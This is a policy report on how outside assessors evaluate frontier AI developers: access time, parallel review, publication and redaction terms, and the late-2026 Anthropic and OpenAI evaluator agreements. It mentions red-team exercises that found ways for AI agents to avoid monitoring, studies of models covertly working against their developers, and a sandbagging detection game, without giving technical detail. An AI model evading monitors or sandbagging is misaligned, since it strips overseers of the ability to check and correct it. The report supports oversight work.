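The closest evidence from a real release comes from Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received its first version of the model twelve days before launch. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. This doesn't tell us what Apollo would have found with another month.

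More time may also have helped the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who revised their report significantly after staying for six days instead of two. But they also received more transcripts, so the extra days can't explain all the revisions. More time is of limited use to a team whose methods don't work. In the sandbagging game, the team still did worse than a coin toss after getting another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models.

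Nobody appears to have compared short and long access by giving similar teams the same model for different periods. Having every assessor record the date of each finding would be easier and would still provide some evidence. If a team with four weeks found most of its serious flaws in the first five days, shorter windows would look reasonable. If it was still finding them at the same rate in the last week, even four weeks would be too short.

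### The developers' case against long windows

Charnock and colleagues accept that long engagements burden developers. Employees have to supervise the engagements, which may also delay a release. METR's list of evaluations includes five in 2025 that covered OpenAI models. If each had taken 20 business days, METR would have been testing them for 100 business days, about two-fifths of the working year. A company that waits also bears the burden alone if its rivals don't wait, and its customers may have to keep using an older model with weaker safeguards.

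The developers' best objection is that a longer window can mean testing an older model. If the release date is fixed, an assessor who wants 20 business days has to test a version that will be a month old by release. Suppose the extra time lowers the assessor's miss rate from 40 to 25 per cent, but 20 per cent of the final product's flaws arise after the tested version. The assessor would then miss 40 per cent of the final product's flaws, the same share as in a short test of the final version.

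This is a reason to split assessors' time between an early version and the final one, but a weak reason to give them only four days. METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release, so a developer has given assessors nearly the recommended period at least once. Charnock and colleagues also suggest appointing one employee to coordinate each assessment and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. Assessors could build and debug their tests on the previous model, then spend their time with the new one running them.

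Developers can schedule some assessments between releases, because they keep most of their monitoring systems when they change models. METR ran a three-week red-teaming exercise inside Anthropic. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research later spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

### Working in parallel or in sequence

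Two teams working at the same time finish in fewer calendar days than two working one after the other. If neither sees the other's findings, the developer also gets a clean measure of how much those findings overlap. The drawback is duplicated work. If a product has 100 flaws and each team independently finds 60, together they find 84, including 36 that both find.

A later team that has read the earlier report can concentrate on the 40 flaws still missing. If this lets it find 70 per cent of them instead of 60, the total rises from 84 to 88. But after reading the report, the later team may also look where the earlier one looked. If it then finds only 40 per cent of the missing flaws, the total falls to 76. The AI investigator in *AuditBench* had this problem when it read another tool's results and followed up that tool's ideas instead of its own. The developer also can no longer measure how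 much the teams' findings overlap, because the later team has little reason to report flaws already on the list.

Assessors can face the same risk when the earlier report comes from inside the company. While reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated AI research, METR received a draft of an internal review of the same document. Such a draft is useful because it may reveal objections that the company's final report doesn't answer. To avoid adopting the draft's framing, an assessor could write down its own concerns first.

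A mixed design gets most of the benefits of both arrangements:

1. Both teams work on the same frozen version without seeing each other's findings, and submit dated lists.
2. They exchange lists, and each tries to reproduce and extend what the other found.
3. The developer fixes the flaws.
4. At least one team tests the fixes on the version that the developer intends to release, and looks for flaws in anything else that has changed.

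The return visit should include variations on the original attacks, because a developer can block one exact prompt without fixing the weakness behind it. A team that didn't find the flaw may be better at testing the fix, since it is less attached to the original attack method. With only four days, there is no time for this, and the best a developer can do is probably to have the teams work in parallel without seeing each other's results, then briefly compare findings.

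### When to assess again

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want assessors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and they want those conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions change. Assessors would review slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would each trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor things that can change overnight, such as a product's settings.

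METR already combines regular reviews with assessments of individual models. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two broad risk exercises in 2026, one in February and March and the other from August to October, alongside its reports on particular models. But regular reviews can be slow to appear. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. By then it had already published an evaluation of a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5.

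A change in the developer's documents can also trigger further review. METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and promised to update its review if changes in the public version materially affected its opinions.

A new model doesn't always need a full assessment. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR built on its earlier work on GPT-5 and looked for risky changes in the model's architecture, what its training rewarded and what it could do, such as through new tools or permissions. METR found none and judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement. Developers make similar comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its risk finding partly on the model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed.

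Comparisons save time, but any flaw that assessors missed in the older model can pass unnoticed into the new one. Small changes also add up. If ten updates each make a model 5 per cent more capable on some measure, none of them looks important, but together they make it 63 per cent more capable. The developer should therefore compare each version with the last one that was fully assessed, and order another full assessment when the total change passes an agreed limit.

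Giving a model new tools should prompt another assessment, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Incidents at other companies should too. For example, OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own records. If an incident involves a shared vendor or test, every developer using that vendor or test has reason to reassess.

Fully assessing every minor update would leave too few assessors for the major ones. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capability would justify grey-box access and a step-change might call for full access to the model.

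## What contracts allow assessors to see and publish

Good timing and full access are of little use to outsiders if the developer decides which reports they can read. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and three independent assessors each have a 40 per cent chance of missing it. If the developer must publish every report, readers stay unaware of the flaw only if all three assessors miss it, which happens 6.4 per cent of the time. If the developer can publish whichever report it likes, it needs only one assessor to have missed the flaw. The chance of that is:

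P(at least one clean report) = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

For three assessors, this is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. Under this rule, each extra assessor gives the developer another chance to get a report it would like to show.

| Assessors | Developer has a clean report to show | Every report is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% |
| 3 | 78% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 92% | 1.0% |

Selection also weakens a clean report as evidence. If a reader thinks the flaw is as likely to be present as absent, and the false alarm rate is still 5 per cent, a clean report from the only assessor should lower the reader's estimate of the probability that the flaw is present to about 30 per cent. If the developer picked that report from three, the estimate should fall only to 44 per cent. But a reader who doesn't know about the other two assessors can't make this correction.

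The developer isn't misled, because it reads all three reports and has a 94 per cent chance of learning about the flaw. So several assessors can make a product safer even if nothing is published, as long as the developer fixes what they find. Publication matters to customers, regulators, later assessors and anyone else who relies on the reports. It also gives a reluctant developer another reason to fix flaws.

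### Reports that can disappear

There is no public evidence that an AI developer has commissioned several reports on one question and shown only the most favorable. But some arrangements have allowed unwelcome results to go unpublished.

The clearest case of companies controlling what assessors publish is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge. Each company could leave the exercise without public mention at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. All four stayed, but readers can't tell from the list of participants whether another company left. The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR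 sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR disclosed all this and stands by its conclusions. The companies also had no right to approve the public report, and METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements. A stricter design might have attracted fewer companies. Still, anyone using the report to compare developers would be relying on a document that METR wrote partly to avoid such comparisons.

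Other terms give the developer more control over what is published. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it reports outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which lets OpenAI decide what is relevant. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an assessor from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic could review and edit the public summary of METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text.

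Assessors do sometimes publish unfavourable verdicts, however. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

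### The agreements of late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

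Ten days later Anthropic announced three tiers of access. Assessors in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can redact their reports. Those in the third have similar publication rights and almost as much access as an employee. METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first. OpenAI announced its four assessors in November.

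The next two tables compare the agreements, using descriptions from Reuters, Transluce and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), with some details from other press reports. The first table covers the work itself.

| Agreement | What the assessor examines | Length | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | Not stated | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
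| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Not stated | More limited than METR's |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Model capabilities, resistance to attack and whether models behave as intended | Not stated | Under negotiation in October |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
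| OpenAI and Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring systems | Not stated | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |

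The second covers interviews and publication.

| Agreement | Talking to staff | Developer's control over the report | What the assessor can say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Narrow redactions, no veto | Can dispute them publicly without revealing the content |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Not stated | Anthropic must approve publication | Not stated |
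| Anthropic and Faculty | Not stated | Under negotiation in October | Not stated |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI pre-approves contacts | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Not stated | Can redact confidential information | Not stated |
| OpenAI and METR | Not stated | Can redact confidential information | Not stated |
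| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI pre-approves researchers | Can request redaction of non-public information, and bars results on internal-only models | Can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI told Reuters that its assessors can generally disclose whether the company made major redactions. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarizes a TechCrunch story.

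Transluce has published the most complete terms. It can ask OpenAI for more access during the six weeks and will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part. Transluce can take disagreements to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

The rules on conflicts of interest are patchier. METR and Transluce take no payment, but Anthropic is paying Accenture, Faculty's parent company, directly. An open letter from evaluators says embedded assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the developer. Accenture has such business with Anthropic. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Readers of Goodfire's findings should know this, though it doesn't show that the findings will be biased.

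None of the terms described by Reuters or Transluce includes a *cooling-off period*, a required wait before an assessor can take a job with the developer or one of its rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the parties were discussing a ban on evaluators working inside two companies at once. METR could send different people to Anthropic and OpenAI if the ban applied to individuals, but would have to leave one of the companies if it applied to organisations. That company would struggle to replace METR because the field is so small.

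### Which questions get two assessors

The agreements provide some redundancy at OpenAI. Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. METR's search for misbehaviour in the large training run overlaps with the first claim. Its assessment of OpenAI's monitors, which has only been agreed in preliminary form, could overlap with the fourth.

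Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests is relevant to the second claim. Apollo seems to be the only assessor checking what models have done in internal use, and Goodfire is the only one whose main task is to examine their inner workings.

Even the overlap between Apollo and METR may be smaller than it looks. METR will study one particular training run, while Apollo will receive models and checkpoints that OpenAI selects. If those come from a different run, the two assessors will ask similar questions about different models, and neither can catch what the other missed. OpenAI could prevent this by also giving Apollo checkpoints from METR's run.

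The work is more clearly divided at Anthropic. METR's *Updates* lists its reviews of two sections of the August risk report, those on misalignment in high-stakes settings and automated research. SecureBio is assigned the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Faculty may provide a second opinion on misalignment, depending on what it agrees with Anthropic.

The tiers could also limit what readers gain from a second assessor. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new assessors while they learn how its models work. But a newcomer with different methods may be the most likely to find what METR missed. Suppose METR and a first-tier assessor examine the same question and each independently misses 40 per cent of flaws. If both could publish, readers would not learn of 16 per cent of the flaws. If Anthropic blocked every unfavourable report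 from the first-tier assessor, that figure would rise to 40 per cent, the same as with METR alone. Nothing suggests that Anthropic intends to do this, and SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review.

### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring systems by attacking them, in an exercise that was also a trial of embedded assessment. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, OpenAI gave the two researchers access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new ways for agents to avoid monitoring or get around restrictions.

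OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and, unlike in some earlier assessments, the two organisations couldn't independently disclose those redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

OpenAI told the researchers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during the exercise, while the researchers assessed it as it stood on or before 21 July. Readers of the summary therefore have only OpenAI's word that the new system doesn't have the old one's weaknesses.

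A detailed public list of weaknesses in a monitoring system could help an attacker, or an AI model trained on the list, so there was a good reason to keep the full 61-page report private. But OpenAI could give it to the next assessor of the same system. That assessor should finish its own search before reading the report, then test whether the patches work. If it found vulnerabilities that weren't in the report, OpenAI would have some idea of how many the first team had missed. A contract could require this and still keep the technical details private.

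### How redaction weakens a second opinion

Two assessors of the same developer usually face similar redaction rules. If both find a flaw that the developer considers confidential, the developer can remove it from both reports.

Suppose one flaw in four involves information that the developer will always redact, and each assessor independently misses 40 per cent of flaws. With *n* assessors, the chance that readers don't learn of a given flaw is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4^*n*. This is the beta-factor formula again, with redaction as the common cause.

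| Assessors | Readers don't learn of the flaw | Readers get neither the flaw nor a warning, if assessors can disclose important redactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 40% |
| 2 | 37% | 16% |
| 3 | 30% | 6.4% |

Allowing assessors to say that something important is missing therefore restores much of the value of a second assessor. Readers still won't know what the flaw is, but they can ask the developer about it or treat the product more cautiously.

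The warning has to be specific, though. Nearly every report from inside a developer will leave out something harmless, such as a detail of the model's architecture, so a notice that "some information has been removed" would soon mean nothing. The wording in METR's Frontier Risk Report is better. It states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. An assessor can make an informed judgement only if it knows what the developer took out. Anthropic made this possible in 2025 by giving METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A second assessor with both versions could check METR's judgement.

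Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This should keep rumours out of the report. But if an engineer told Apollo and another assessor with the same restriction about an ignored warning, and there was no written record, neither could publish it without OpenAI's help. Apollo can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

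Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one such model. The OpenAI board's safety committee will see the results, so they can still influence OpenAI. But the July attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own tests, which suggests that outsiders have reason to care about models before their release.

### The critics and the developers

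Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that all four assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

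She also said that employees help assessors find their blind spots. That matters even more when there are several assessors, because if OpenAI approves every contact in advance, the assessors may all hear from people who see the company in much the same way. Under Apollo's terms, an employee who isn't on the approved list can still get in touch, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may well deter an employee who has a complaint about a manager.

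OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October made these restrictions look worse. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Korbak knows how outside investigations work because he was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, but both men are in a dispute with the company. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. If staff are afraid to speak, hiring more assessors would not get more information from them.

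OpenAI has also acknowledged that METR's alignment assessment will be "less expansive" than METR proposed, according to Mother Jones. METR had wanted the kind of access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI was doing this voluntarily. He still concluded that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise, and thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work.

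Anthropic's agreement with METR has attracted less criticism, but more access doesn't give assessors more time. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic had compared METR's team to the inspectors regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that the banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established practice.

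Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access. METR and Redwood, for example, say that while writing their Hugging Face report they worried that developers might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted it. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say that apart from these edits, nothing important to their conclusions was removed.

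Developers worry most that assessors will carry secrets to rivals. The concern is serious because how a company trains a model may be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence of why the model misbehaves. Thieves also target assessors. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR lets its researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study, and restricts which programs can run on its computers (METR, 2026).

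These worries justify some terms better than others. Using the developer's own devices on its premises, as in the OpenAI pilot, protects secrets without affecting the conclusions. So does a short list of things the assessor can't publish. Requiring approval for the whole report goes much further, because it lets the developer block findings that contain no secrets. Anthropic is also reasonably concerned that new assessors may misunderstand its models, but it could correct their mistakes without a veto. METR sent the companies in its risk report a draft one week before publication and made minor changes for accuracy, without asking for their approval.

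### Terms that would help any assessor

Most published proposals would help a single assessor as much as several. According to Reuters, METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that assessors disclose redactions and limits on their access. In their open letter, the evaluators also asked for control over their findings and protection from retaliation. OpenAI said in September that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose their methods and conflicts.

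Transluce will document the conditions of its work at OpenAI under the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, as SecureBio did for Astra. These disclosures let readers discount a rushed or restricted assessment. But a developer could engage three assessors who all follow the standard and still highlight only the most flattering report, unless the contracts let the other two publish.

Brundage and colleagues advise fixing questions and criteria in advance. This makes it harder to adjust a test to fit the answer, but it doesn't show whether someone else got a different answer.

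### Terms that make a second assessor useful

A developer that wants credit for engaging several assessors needs further terms, the most important being a public register that lists every engagement before its results are known. Each entry would list the assessor, the question, the model and the expected finishing date, and would later show whether a report had appeared. To keep an unreleased model secret, the developer could use a code name or deposit the entry with an outside body until release.

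With a register, hiding a report would count against the developer. Suppose a reader again starts by putting the chance of a flaw at 50 per cent, and the register shows three engagements but only one published report, which is clean. Assuming the developer would have published the other two reports if they were clean, the reader should now put the chance at 98 per cent, compared with 44 per cent if the reader knows only that the developer chose the best of three. Sometimes a report will be missing for a good reason, such as an assessor falling ill, so the register should also give the reason. METR's proposals and the evaluators' letter don't include such a register, at least as Reuters summarises them, so the case for it rests on this arithmetic.

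The contracts should also stop the developer from choosing which reports are published. They could require each assessor to publish its main conclusion by a fixed date, whatever the result, subject only to listed redactions. METR already calls for timely publication, and the letter calls for assessors to control their findings. Two further rules follow from the argument about selection. Every assessor of the same question should have the same deadline, and an assessor should be free to say so if the developer ends its engagement early.

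Readers also need to know what the assessors have in common. Ghanem and Al-Bander's three grades would cover much of this, and Brundage and colleagues' highest level of assurance rules out shared dependencies. A practical disclosure for today's assessments would list each assessor's test suites, AI analysis models, vendors and major funders. A reader comparing two lists could see, for example, that both teams had relied on the same AI model to read their transcripts. These lists need not reveal any of the developer's secrets.

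Contracts should also keep parallel teams from seeing each other's findings until both have submitted them. A developer could do this with access controls like those METR uses for confidentiality. Ordinary confidentiality agreements may prevent assessors from comparing findings even after submission, so the contracts need to explicitly allow this. Blind testing appears in the literature, but the recommendation to permit comparison afterwards is this report's own inference.

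Finally, the assessors should publish their disagreements. A table showing which assessor found each flaw would cover most of them, and a short joint note could add any finding that the other team tried and failed to reproduce. The developer could redact technical details but not the number of disagreements. This recommendation is also inferred from the value of comparing findings, and nobody seems to have tried it with AI assessors.

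Uninvited testers provide a check that doesn't depend on contracts. In a 2024 letter, more than 200 researchers asked for a safe harbour and direct channels for reporting flaws, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance complained that the only way to have an impact was to embarrass a company publicly. If a developer published how many confirmed flaws were reported through such a channel, readers would have some evidence of what the hired assessors had missed.

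Uninvited testers can usually study only released products, so they can't replace assessors with internal access. They also don't help much when a developer ignores their reports. The other terms are voluntary too, except where the law requires an audit, and a developer could respond to stricter terms by engaging fewer assessors. A register of engagements would at least make that visible.
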